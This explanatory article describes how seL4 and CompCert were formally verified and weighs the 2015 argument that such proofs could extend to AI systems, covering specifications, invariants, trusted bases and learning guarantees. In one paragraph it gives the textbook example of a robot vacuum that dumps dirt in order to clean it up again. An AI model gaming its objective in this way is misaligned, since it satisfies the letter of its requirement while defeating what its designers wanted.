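# Verified software such as seL4 and CompCert as a model for verifying AI

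## What is verified software, and why was it cited for AI in 2015?

Verified software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written requirement for every possible input. Ordinary software is tested, which checks only the inputs somebody tried. seL4 and CompCert are among the best-known verified programs. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. In 2015 three researchers cited seL4, and a US defence programme it had helped to inspire, as a sign that people might be able to prove properties of artificial intelligence too.

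Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) made this claim in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *AI Magazine*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on making AI beneficial. Their text was the basis of an open letter that had by then drawn over 8,000 signatures (now 11,251), including those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Stephen Hawking. The signatures are weak evidence about verification, though. The letter is a few paragraphs in support of research that keeps AI robust and beneficial, and it lists formal methods among half a dozen relevant disciplines. seL4 appears only in the attached document, as one example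 among dozens.

Russell and colleagues wrote that software verification had advanced significantly, and they gave two examples. One was seL4, whose developers had checked it mathematically against a formal specification, giving a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The other was HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a program in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work to build highly reliable software from scratch using formal methods. They wrote that engineers should be able to build AI systems on top of verified software and also verify the designs of the AI systems themselves, particularly designs made up of separate components.

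The strength of that step depends on what a proof about a program establishes, which a very small program can show.

### Testing and proving a small program

A simple program might take two whole numbers, a and b, and return the larger: a if a > b, and b otherwise. A tester could try a few hundred pairs, such as 3 and 5, and get the right answer each time. But computers commonly store a whole number in 32 bits, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

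A proof is an argument about all the pairs at once, and it needs something to argue towards. That is the *specification*, the precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. A natural first attempt, with r for the result, is:

r ≥ a and r ≥ b

The program satisfies this. So does a program that ignores a and b and always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest value that fits in 32 bits when one bit goes to the sign. The specification is true of the good program and nearly useless, since it is just as true of a silly one. The missing clause is that r must be one of the two numbers:

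r ≥ a and r ≥ b and (r = a or r = b)

Now only one answer will do. (If r and s both qualify, then s is either a or b, so r ≥ s; by the same reasoning s ≥ r, and they are equal.)

The proof has two cases. If a > b, the program returns a, which is at least a, greater than b, and one of the two numbers. Otherwise, b is at least as large as a and the program returns b, so the three clauses of the specification hold again. Every pair of numbers falls into one of these cases, so the program meets the specification for every pair, including those nobody will ever test.

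*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input. When the requirement fully determines the result, the proof establishes *functional correctness*, meaning that the program does exactly what its specification says. Engineers often settle for a weaker specification, such as "the program never crashes", which a program can meet while returning wrong results.

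A proof about thousands of lines of code is as easy to get wrong as the code itself, so people write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that checks every step.

A specification can also leave some things open on purpose. For example, if a program must report whether the first or second of two numbers is larger, the specification can allow either answer when they are equal, even though the actual program will always give the same one. A proof of *refinement* shows that a more abstract description allows every behaviour of a detailed program. The seL4 team proved that a kernel's C code refines a fairly short description of the kernel.

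Sometimes it is easier to prove a small checker correct than to prove the program itself. A complicated, untrustworthy program proposes r, and the checker accepts r if it meets the three clauses above and rejects it otherwise. The proof of this *verified checker* then covers every answer it accepts, whatever produced that answer. This is no help in finding the larger of two numbers, because the checker is as long as the program. It helps when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with the factors of a large number.

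Another version of the program uses subtraction, returning a if a − b > 0 and b otherwise. In ordinary arithmetic, a − b is positive exactly when a is larger than b, so the two-case proof still works. But if a = 2,000,000,000 and b = −2,000,000,000, the difference is 4 billion, which does not fit in 32 signed bits. On a machine whose numbers wrap round, the result is −294,967,296, and the program returns b, the smaller number. The proof is correct for whole numbers of unlimited size, but the program runs on 32-bit integers.

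Every proof about a program depends on *environment assumptions* about the machine and the world in which the program runs. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof's conclusion to hold: the mathematical model of the hardware, any unproved code (often including the compiler), and the proof assistant's checking program. Physical tampering can make an assumption false. Benjamin Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave an example in *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He said that a proof may assume that the hardware behaves correctly, and that this may stop being true once an attacker has a hair dryer and access to the processor.

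### The argument for AI

An AI system includes software that runs on an operating system and a processor, and a flaw in any of these layers can crash it or let an attacker in. In 2015, Russell and colleagues expected verified low-level software and hardware to remove large classes of such bugs. They cited Heartbleed and the Bash bug, two security holes that had made news the year before, as the type of vulnerability this approach could make rarer. They added that verification is only as strong as the assumptions behind the specification. This part of their argument relies little on analogy, because a kernel's guarantees hold whatever program runs on top, including AI. But those guarantees don't cover the program's decisions, so an AI system that drives a car badly will still drive badly on a verified kernel.

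A bolder idea is that an AI system made of components might inherit a guarantee from them, if engineers prove something about each component and then combine the results according to how the components connect. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, described how this works for ordinary software in an interview with MIRI. In his example, a critical device has a log that only its logging component may write to. Engineers could examine every other component that can write files and prove that none of them ever writes to the log. Alternatively, they could put a small filter between those components and the file system, which refuses any request to write to the log and passes the rest. The filter is only a few lines long and easy to prove correct, but engineers must also ensure that nothing can bypass it. A verified kernel provides this through *isolation*, the guarantee that separate programs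 affect one another only through permitted channels. Together, the proofs of the filter and the kernel and the description of how the components connect establish a property of the whole device.

Russell and colleagues had in mind the textbook agent described by Russell and Peter Norvig, which has separate modules for predicting what will happen, estimating the present state of the world, scoring outcomes, choosing actions, and learning. That design looks like something an engineer could verify piece by piece. For richer designs, they conceded that nobody yet had a formal "algebra" to define and compare the possibilities. Klein's filter illustrates a further difficulty. Guarantees can be combined only if each component has one, stated precisely enough to prove. "Refuses any request to write to the log" is precise enough, but "predicts what will happen" is not, or at least it is not obvious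 what the theorem would be.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" identifies the main difference between verifying traditional software and verifying AI. The correctness of traditional software is relative to a fixed and known machine model, whereas AI systems, especially robots, act in environments that their designers know only in part. The subtracting program failed because its proof used a bad model of the machine, but a good model of 32-bit arithmetic is available to anyone. No such model of a city street exists. The paper suggests proving instead that the system acts correctly given what it knows. For example, an engineer might prove that a car brakes whenever its sensors report an obstacle, but this proof would not protect a pedestrian whom the sensors miss.

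Ignorance of the surroundings is also why designers use learning, and learning makes the proof harder. In a neural network nobody writes the rule that turns inputs into outputs; training sets a large collection of numbers, the *weights*, and these determine what the network computes. A *learned agent* is a system that chooses its actions by means of such a network. There are guarantees for learning, but they take a different form from those above. Learning theorists state them with two small numbers, ε and δ: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule errs on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. In the simplest textbook version, a learner picks from N candidate rules one that fits all its examples, and the guarantee calls for about

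(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings. For an error rate of one percent the formula then asks for some 2.2 billion examples, every one of them an independent draw from the same source as the cases the network will later meet. Networks often do well on far fewer, but then without this guarantee. Russell and colleagues called the settings that these theorems cover somewhat unrealistic and the sample sizes prohibitive.

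Someone still has to prove that the learning software correctly implements the intended learning algorithm, which is a verification problem like seL4's. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" said in 2015 that much remained to be done before anyone could be highly confident that a learning agent would learn to meet its design criteria in realistic conditions. It also described a longer-term obstacle for systems that rewrite themselves. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish that a similar system is reliable. An agent that requires a proof before adopting an improved version of itself may therefore be unable to get one.

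### If φ, then ψ

Russell and colleagues put the whole matter into one sentence form. A verification theorem about an agent reads: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. (The Greek letters, phi and psi, stand for whatever conditions the designer writes down.)

The subtracting program fits the form. Let φ be "a, b and a − b all fit in 32 bits" and let ψ be the three-clause specification. "If φ, then ψ" is true of that program and easy to prove, but it does not protect a user who enters 2 billion and minus 2 billion, because φ is false for those inputs. Proving the two-clause ψ would not help either, because the program that always returns 2,147,483,647 also satisfies it. A system can therefore go wrong even when the theorem about it is sound, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is not what anybody wanted.

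The two can also combine in a way that is easier to overlook. Suppose a heating controller is proven to keep the thermometer reading at 20 degrees (ψ), assuming the thermometer is in the room (φ). If somebody moves the thermometer to an icy window sill, the controller still satisfies ψ, but it overheats the room to do so. Satisfying ψ would have been harmless if φ had held.

The paper's example of a bad requirement ψ, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its dirt container, it will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up, and dump it again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

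*Verification* means establishing that a system meets its formal requirements ("did I build the system right?"). *Validity* means that a system meeting those requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences ("did I build the right system?"). Given φ, an engineer with a proof assistant can settle verification for good. A proof assistant cannot settle validity in the same way, because there is nothing formal to prove ψ against. Anyone can compare the three clauses by eye with the meaning of "larger", but Russell and colleagues noted that "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition, so nobody can straightforwardly prove that satisfying ψ leads to a beneficial agent. They also observed that, even for ordinary software, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

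Writing a specification can still improve a program before anyone proves anything about it. Pierce told MIRI about Unison, a program he helped write that keeps copies of files on two computers in sync. He had built several such programs before and always found odd cases in which they misbehaved. For Unison, his team first wrote a precise, much simplified specification. One condition was that when the program stops, every part of the file system is either up to date or exactly as it was. Because a user can kill the program or a machine can restart at any time, this condition has to hold at every moment of the run. The programmers had to add protective steps in many places, often for subtle reasons, and Pierce thought that finding all those places afterwards would have been nearly impossible. The specification helped because the condition could be stated in terms of files.

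In 2015, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, thought computer scientists could verify only specific, low-level requirements, such as that a number stays within a range or that an algorithm cannot read data outside its bounds. He thought they lacked the mathematical tools to state complicated requirements about the real world. Steinhardt had signed the open letter and was sympathetic to the article's aims. His views appear in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), the notes of a discussion with the foundation, which was looking into AI risk.

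### Who cited which project

The 2015 article names only seL4 and HACMS as precedents for verified AI. Neither the article nor the matching passage in the January 2015 draft, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote under the same title, mentions CompCert or any other compiler. Later accounts tend to group seL4, CompCert and HACMS together as the precedent.

CompCert is indirectly connected to the citation through Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA. In an interview that Iskander (2018) posted as *Professor Kathleen Fisher*, she said she arrived at DARPA knowing of seL4 and "the Coq C compiler", which is CompCert, and had the idea of applying the mathematical approach of both projects to operating-system software. In a talk, *Using Formal Methods to Eliminate Exploitable Bugs*, she also presented both as evidence that verification had finally reached programs complex enough to be useful,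 though her claim was about software, not AI.

In MIRI's interviews, AI risk researchers spoke with people who did the proofs, and the interviewees were generally more cautious than the interviewers. *Lennart Beringer on the Verified Software Toolchain* (2014) covers CompCert in the most detail. Beringer, a Princeton researcher whose tools connect to the compiler, credited its creator, Xavier Leroy, with showing that proofs done with a proof assistant scale to real programming languages and to an industrial-strength optimising compiler. The interview does not mention AI.

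Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, interviewed Klein and asked him how to get high assurance for the very autonomous systems of the future. Klein replied that there were no very good solutions yet, and that his field was "still struggling to build simpler systems properly". He found the HACMS work encouraging, including a design in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one misbehaves. He also thought that a system doing its own reasoning could in principle be safe, if its builders could show that the reasoning was sound and could explore the conclusions it might reach in the situations they expected. But he said that a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour was by definition impossible to verify, because nobody would know what it was going to do, and that people would have to deal with it more as they deal with each other.

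Pierce's project was SAFE, another DARPA-backed effort, which the 2015 article cites under security. His team had hoped to verify its operating system in the style of seL4 and gave up, he told MIRI, because the code was too big and changed too fast for a small group. They proved models of the key mechanisms and tested larger parts on random inputs. Muehlhauser asked for a gut estimate of what that was worth. If a well-engineered but unverified system scores 1 for security and a fully verified one scores 8, Pierce said, a finished SAFE might get a 4. (He kept the top of the scale below 10 because of the hair dryer and its relatives.)

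Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) cited the open letter when calling for proposals. In July 2015 the institute picked 37 teams to share about $7 million, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. One grant was very close in spirit to the verified-software projects, although its summary names none of them. In *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, Alex Aiken of Stanford proposed to write programs that update beliefs in the light of evidence, and to prove that they do so according to the laws of probability. The institute recommended $100,813 for the project. Such a proof would show that a program reasons correctly from its probabilistic model, but not that the model is true.

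Other abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* borrowed the idea more loosely. One team wanted "certificates" of accuracy for probabilistic reasoning, as in formal verification. Another planned to study the Gödel problem by building toy agents that prove things about their own modifications. Researchers at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who also received a grant, argued against the whole approach. They wrote that proofs about self-improving machines depend on idealised assumptions about the world and run into logical paradoxes, "thus not proving much at all". They proposed letting a system make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience justified.

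The closest follow-up to the 2015 article is Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a survey that Richard Mallah wrote for a conference in January 2017 and that borrows heavily from the article. Its section on formal software verification describes seL4 in almost the same words, cites HACMS only as a reference, and names no compiler. Mallah repeated that engineers should in many cases be able to verify the designs of AI systems. He was more open than the 2015 article about the fact that verified software costs much more to produce than ordinary software, and he noted that verifying just the lower layers often brings much of the benefit with appreciably less effort. He also added a requirement that the 2015 passage on seL4 had left out. Engineers must verify the models that a system learns as well as the implementation of its algorithms, because data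 determines more of what a learning system does than it does for conventional software.

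## How was the seL4 kernel proved correct?

Gerwin Klein's team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, described the kernel at three levels of detail, the lowest being the C code, and proved that each level refines the one above it. They finished the proof on 29 July 2009. They could finish it partly because seL4 does very little compared with other kernels.

### What a microkernel leaves out

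Code that runs in a processor's privileged mode can access any part of the machine, so a bug there can do any amount of damage. Mainstream kernels run millions of lines in that mode. A *microkernel* keeps only the code that cannot work anywhere else. The seL4 microkernel now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines, according to *seL4* (2026) by Gernot Heiser, one of its creators. It provides threads (separate streams of execution), address spaces (each program's private view of memory), a way for programs to call and signal each other, and the delivery of hardware interrupts. File systems, networking and device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. In 2009, the one exception was a small timer driver.

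Programs control all of this through *capabilities*. A capability is a token that identifies an object, such as a thread, a channel or a block of memory, and carries certain rights over it. A program cannot do anything to an object without a capability to it. A holder can pass on a copy, with the same rights or fewer, and can later revoke it. The kernel has to track which capabilities were derived from which, and much of the proof's difficulty lay in this bookkeeping.

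### Three descriptions of one kernel

The most general description is the abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle that define what each call to the kernel does, including its argument format and error codes. It uses sets, lists and trees without specifying how a processor would store them. Where several outcomes would be acceptable, it allows all of them. For example, its scheduler, the part that decides which thread runs next, is only a few lines long and can pick any ready thread or run the idle thread instead.

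The executable model comes next and has all the data structures of the finished kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues explain in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's designers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language in which a function's side effects are explicit. They ran it on a simulator with real user programs, and a tool translated it into 13,000 lines of Isabelle. In this version the scheduler searches a set of queues from the highest priority down and takes the first thread that can run. Nobody needs to trust the translation tool, because the proof is about the resulting Isabelle text and ultimately the C code, not the Haskell prototype.

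The programmers then rewrote the prototype in C by hand, because Haskell programs need a support system much bigger than the whole kernel, and that system sometimes pauses to clean up memory, which is unacceptable in a real-time system. Writing the C version took about two months of one person's work. To prove anything about it, the team had to define in Isabelle what C code means, with memory modeled as a function from addresses to bytes. A parser translates the kernel's source into Isabelle using that definition. This translation is part of the trusted base, since a mistake in it would mean the theorem was about a different program.

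### One system call

Free memory in seL4 comes in *untyped* blocks. A program that holds a capability to a block can ask the kernel to retype it, which means turning it into an object such as the record that describes a new thread. If the block has been used before, a leftover reference to its old contents would let a program read or overwrite the new record, so the kernel must refuse to retype the block until every old reference is gone.

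In the abstract specification, capabilities form a tree in which each one's children are the capabilities derived from it. A used block can be retyped only if its capability has no children. The executable model replaces the tree with a doubly linked list in which a capability's descendants come directly after it, so the kernel checks only the next entry. The C code does the same with capabilities packed into a few machine words, and the test is a quick pointer comparison.

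To show that the shortcut is faithful, the team defined a relation R between states of the two kernels. R(σ, s) holds when the detailed state s represents the abstract state σ, which for this part means that the list in s encodes the tree in σ. Then they proved, for every possible step:

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

Whatever the detailed kernel does, the abstract kernel could have done something that matches. Retyping has two cases. If the next entry in the list is a child, the detailed kernel returns an error, and the proof must show that the tree has a child too, so that the abstract kernel returns the same error. Otherwise, the detailed kernel creates the object, and the proof must show that the tree has no children, that the abstract kernel may create the same object, and that the new list encodes the new tree.

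Since R holds again after each step, every run of the detailed kernel has a matching abstract run. In the 2010 journal version of *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues specified that R is equality for everything programs can observe, so a program cannot tell which kernel it is running on. The team proved this correspondence once between the abstract specification and the executable model, and again between the executable model and the C code. Together, the two theorems prove that the C code refines the abstract specification.

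The model also includes the steps that user programs take. The team let these steps change anything the program can access, in any way, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs along with well-behaved ones.

### Invariants

Checking one neighbour in a list does not obviously establish that nothing in the whole machine refers to a block of memory. It is enough only because certain other facts are always true. Such facts are *invariants*: they hold before and after every call to the kernel. Klein and colleagues gave a simplified version of the argument for retyping, which uses three of them:

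- If an object is live, meaning that it contains references to other objects, then somewhere there is a capability to it.
- If a capability points to an object inside an untyped block, then it is a descendant of the block's own capability.
- If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x, directly or through other objects.

If the block's capability has no children, then by the second fact no capability points to anything inside the block, so by the first fact nothing inside it is live. If an object elsewhere still referred to an old object in the block, then by the third fact the old object would contain a reference leading back, which would make it live. Since nothing in the block is live, no such reference exists, and the kernel can safely reuse the memory.

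The argument is short, but it depends on the three facts being true whenever a retyping call arrives. The team therefore has to prove that every kernel operation preserves them, including retyping itself and operations unrelated to memory. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) includes one theorem of this kind, named `cap_swap_valid_objs` in the seL4 files. It establishes that if the kernel's objects are well formed before two capabilities swap places, they are well formed afterwards.

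Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants at the various levels. Some are simple, such as the rule that no two objects overlap in memory, which a type-safe programming language would have partly guaranteed. Others concern links in lists, and the hardest are specific to seL4's algorithms. In the first refinement step, the team spent 80 percent of its effort establishing invariants and 20 percent matching the executable model to the abstract specification.

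Because of invariants, even a small change to the code can require a lot of proof work. After the first refinement proof, the team added *reply capabilities*, single-use tokens that let a program answer a call. The change touched less than 5 percent of the code, but it made the kernel create and delete capabilities in new places. This broke several facts the team had already established, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, 17 percent of the original effort. By contrast, a new call that bundled some existing ones took a day to build and less than a week to prove.

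### What the proof turned up

The work exposed mistakes at every level. During the first refinement step, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable model. Roughly half of these fixed real errors, such as a missing check on a program's input. The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and early use and the rest during the proof. Most were typos or misreadings, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. One bug involved the interrupt controller, which returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code tested for that value, but in one place it tested for zero.

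The completed proof showed that the C code never reads through a null pointer, overruns an array or gets stuck in a loop, because the specification contains no such behaviour. The proof could not establish whether the specification described what users wanted. Klein and colleagues raised the cynic's objection that the code might now have exactly the bugs that the specification has. They answered that the specification is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so people can examine it and prove further things about it.

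### Choices made for the sake of the proof

The team designed seL4 and its proof together and avoided features that would have made the proof much harder, especially concurrency. If other activity can run between two kernel steps, A and B, the proof must show that A leaves everything in order for any activity that might intervene, and that each such activity leaves everything in order for B. The proof therefore covers seL4 running on one processor core, with interrupts mostly switched off. A few long operations, chiefly deleting an object, contain points where the kernel checks whether an interrupt is waiting. If one is, the kernel backs out completely, handles the interrupt, and restarts the operation, repeating all its checks. During a deletion, it stores its progress in the last remaining capability to the object, and the team named this capability a zombie.

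The kernel also has no heap, the pool from which most programs draw memory as they run. A program that creates a new thread must supply the memory from its own untyped blocks, so the kernel itself can never run out. The proof only needs to cover the mechanism for allocating memory, because a program outside the kernel sets the policy for sharing it.

seL4 is written in a restricted subset of C. The programmers could not take the address of a local variable, because the proof treats local variables as separate from the rest of memory and a pointer to one would break that separation. They also could not use function pointers, `goto` or union types. They did not trust the compiler to handle data packed into individual bits predictably, so they wrote a tool that generates the C code for it along with a proof that the code is correct.

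The kernel was still fast. A one-way message between programs took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a hand-tuned assembly version in a comparable commercial kernel and 756 for that kernel's ordinary C code. The 224-cycle figure came from a fast route for messages that was not yet part of the verified code in 2009, though the proofs for Arm processors now cover it.

### Eleven, twenty or twenty-five person-years

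The 2009 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The other 1,200 C lines start the machine up. The proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, of which about 165,000 are the two refinement proofs and the rest are libraries, frameworks and generated material.

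People quote three figures for the effort, depending on what they count. The lowest, eleven person-years, covers the proof of this particular kernel. Eight of those went to the step from the abstract specification to the executable model, and a little under three to the step from that model to C. The figure of twenty adds about nine person-years spent on tools, libraries and the formal model of C, which other projects can reuse. The figure of twenty-five covers the whole project, including designing and writing the kernel, which with the abstract specification took about two and a half person-years. It also includes exploratory work and models that the team later abandoned, as Klein noted in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010). Klein also gave the lowest figure as "about twelve".

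In 2009 the team thought they could verify another such kernel in six person-years, or eight including the programming. Klein calculated that the whole project had cost about $700 per line of code, or less than $350 counting only the kernel's own proof. He compared this with a quoted $1,000 per line for a high-level security certification that requires no proof about the code. He admitted that the comparison was not entirely fair, since certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security properties. The proof has kept growing with the kernel, and Heiser puts it at well over a million lines.

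### From C to the processor

In 2009 the team had to assume that the compiler, GCC, did its job correctly. They later removed that assumption on some processors, without proving anything about GCC in general. Instead, an automatic tool takes the compiled kernel and proves that it behaves as the Isabelle model of the C code does. If GCC makes a mistake in this kernel, the tool should fail to find a proof. It relies partly on SONOLAR and Z3, two automatic solvers that, as the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* concedes, give less assurance than Isabelle. (The foundation is the non-profit that now looks after the kernel.)

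### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Functional correctness alone does not show that seL4 keeps programs apart, because a specification might permit interference. The team then proved that the specification has three properties that together make up isolation. *Integrity* means that a program cannot change data without authorisation, *availability* that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources, and *confidentiality* that it cannot learn information without authorisation.

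Proving integrity took far less effort than proving functional correctness because the team never had to go back to the C code. They went through the calls in the abstract specification and showed that each one alters only objects that the caller has the authority to alter. By refinement, the same is true of the C code. The specification is also much shorter than the C and uses trees and sets, and the team had already proved the necessary invariants about it.

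Memory stays available to each program largely because the kernel has no heap. The kernel objects a program creates are stored in that program's own memory, so creating thousands of them cannot use up another program's memory.

Confidentiality is harder to prove because refinement does not automatically preserve it. The specification allows the scheduler to pick any thread that is ready. A kernel that picked one thread when a secret bit was 0 and another when it was 1 would satisfy that specification, but anyone who could see which thread ran would learn the secret. The team therefore had to remove choices that might leak information. The theorem holds only between *domains*, which are groups of threads that take turns on a fixed schedule regardless of what any of them does. Until 2026, developers had to build a single schedule into the kernel and keep it for the system's entire life. In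 June of that year, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, delivered a proved version that can switch schedules while running, for instance to allow longer turns during startup.

All three properties depend on the system's setup. If two programs start out with write access to the same memory, the kernel will let both write to it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a partial remedy in which developers specify which capabilities each program should hold, and a start-up program, verified on some configurations, distributes them accordingly.

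Klein's 2010 paper gives an example of how isolation is useful. A device connects one terminal to either of two networks, say secret and top secret, and must never let information pass between them. The routing software is a full copy of Linux, about a million lines that nobody is going to verify. Each copy has capabilities to just one of the two networks. To switch networks, a manager program of about 2,000 lines shuts that copy down, clears the network cards, and starts a fresh copy with access to the other network. The security argument depends on the kernel, the initial capabilities and the manager, not on how Linux behaves. When Klein wrote, his team had not yet formally linked this high-level description to the detailed layout of capabilities in the running device.

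### What the proofs still take for granted

The foundation's present list of assumptions is short:

- The assembly code is correct. There are about 340 lines of it on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The hardware works as its model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel uses the processor's caches correctly, along with the TLB, a store of recent address translations, and managing them does not affect the kernel's behaviour in other ways.
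- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a good initial state.
- Memory behaves in the standard way while the kernel itself is running. The team proved conditions that justify this, but people chose the conditions, and the proof assistant cannot tell whether they missed one.
- No device other than the processor writes directly to memory in a harmful way, as a network card with a faulty driver could.
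- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The foundation knows this to be false, because the proof leaves out leaks through timing, and proving that new mechanisms prevent them was still a next step in Sison's 2026 talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*.

There is also the logic itself and Isabelle's checker, though the foundation thinks the other assumptions much likelier to cause trouble.

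Experience supports that ranking. The foundation reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009, after years of use and hundreds of tests for every change. It has found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. This is the developers' own record, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, and the foundation also publishes failures. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one that was present in all earlier versions for 32-bit Arm. A program with enough authority over memory could crash the machine by asking the kernel to clean the cache for a block that no longer had an address, which caused a fault inside the kernel. The bug also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache operations work correctly. The theorem "if φ, then ψ" from the 2015 article still held, but its assumption φ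 was false.

The developers fixed more problems in version 17.0.0, for which they audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they thanked Anthropic, the AI company, for reporting several of these problems.

### Coverage in late 2026

Each proof applies to the kernel as configured for a particular kind of processor, with particular features switched on. The table shows only the best-covered configuration for each kind of processor. It combines information from the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and Proofcraft's announcements.

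| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (v7) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes, since August 2026 | none listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | none listed | none listed | none listed |

On 64-bit Arm, which is widely used, the seL4 proof still assumes that the compiler is correct. On ordinary PC processors, it covers only functional correctness.

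Another gap, which has started to close faster than expected, is that the standard verified kernel does not strictly limit how much processor time a thread uses. A newer version does, so a car's braking program, for example, can be guaranteed its share while less important programs run alongside it. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that he expected the newer version's verification to be complete in 2027. Proofcraft finished the functional-correctness proof for RISC-V on 29 June 2026, and the proof for 64-bit Arm is in progress. Work on these proofs uncovered several of the bugs that version 16.0.0 fixed.

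The proofs do not cover seL4 running on multiple cores. At the 2024 seL4 summit, Corey Lewis of Proofcraft, in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, showed the slogan "the world's most highly assured operating system kernel" with an asterisk and the qualification "only when running on a single core". An unverified version of seL4 runs one kernel across several cores, and developers have found bugs in it even after it had matured. Proofcraft is working on a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, which keeps each copy close to the one already verified. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof of another concurrent kernel, the small teaching kernel xv6, down to its machine code on hardware with shared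 memory.

seL4 is in commercial use. Heiser lists electric cars by the Chinese maker NIO, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024, a system called SureVoice for communication between aircraft and the ground, and national security systems. It has also protected autonomous aircraft for years, including the helicopter from DARPA's HACMS programme. He does not specify which of these products use a configuration that the proofs cover, and a product that runs one kernel across several cores would not. Nor has adoption been easy. Because seL4 comes without drivers or a file system, designing a good system on top of it takes expertise that few people have. According to Heiser, most of the successful projects so far either worked closely with the kernel's creators or hired several graduates of their university. He expects this to change as ready-made operating systems built on seL4 become available. One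 of them, LionsOS, comes from his own group and runs the seL4 Foundation's website.

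## How was the CompCert compiler proved correct?

The 2009 proof of seL4 covered the C code but assumed the compiler was correct, although a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. Xavier Leroy, of the French computer science institute Inria, set out to remove this risk for C programs in general. He and his colleagues built CompCert as a chain of small translations and proved that each one preserves the program's behavior. In a few places, they used an unproved algorithm and proved only that the checker for its results was correct.

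### A correct program and a faulty compiler

A C function that sets x to 1 and y to 255, then returns 1 if x is greater than y and 0 otherwise, should return 0. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported that one version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, translated this function into code that returns 1. That version came with a 2008 edition of Ubuntu Linux, whose maintainers had heavily modified the compiler.

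Such errors are called *miscompilations*. The compiler accepts a correct program, gives no warning and produces code that does something else. A programmer could prove in Isabelle or Rocq that the function returns 0, and the proof would be sound, but the computer would still return 1, because the theorem is about the C text. The seL4 team's later check on GCC's output covers only their kernel, whereas a proof of the compiler covers every program compiled with it.

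According to Leroy's 2009 article *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, makers of safety-critical software guarded against compiler bugs by turning off optimisations, so that the compiler's output stayed close to the source, and then reviewing the output by hand. The review took time, and the programs ran slower without optimisation.

Compiler proofs long predate CompCert. Computer scientists published one for arithmetic expressions in 1967 and checked it by machine in 1972. Compilers are well suited to proof because they are "complicated programs with a simple specification", as Leroy (2011) wrote in *Verifying a compiler*. The compiled program should do what the source program does.

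### What the theorem states

The CompCert proof makes "do what the input does" precise using a program's *observable behaviour*. This is the sequence of inputs and outputs the program performs, together with whether it finishes normally, stops with an error or runs forever. It does not include running time or memory use. The notation S ⇓ B means that program S can run with behaviour B.

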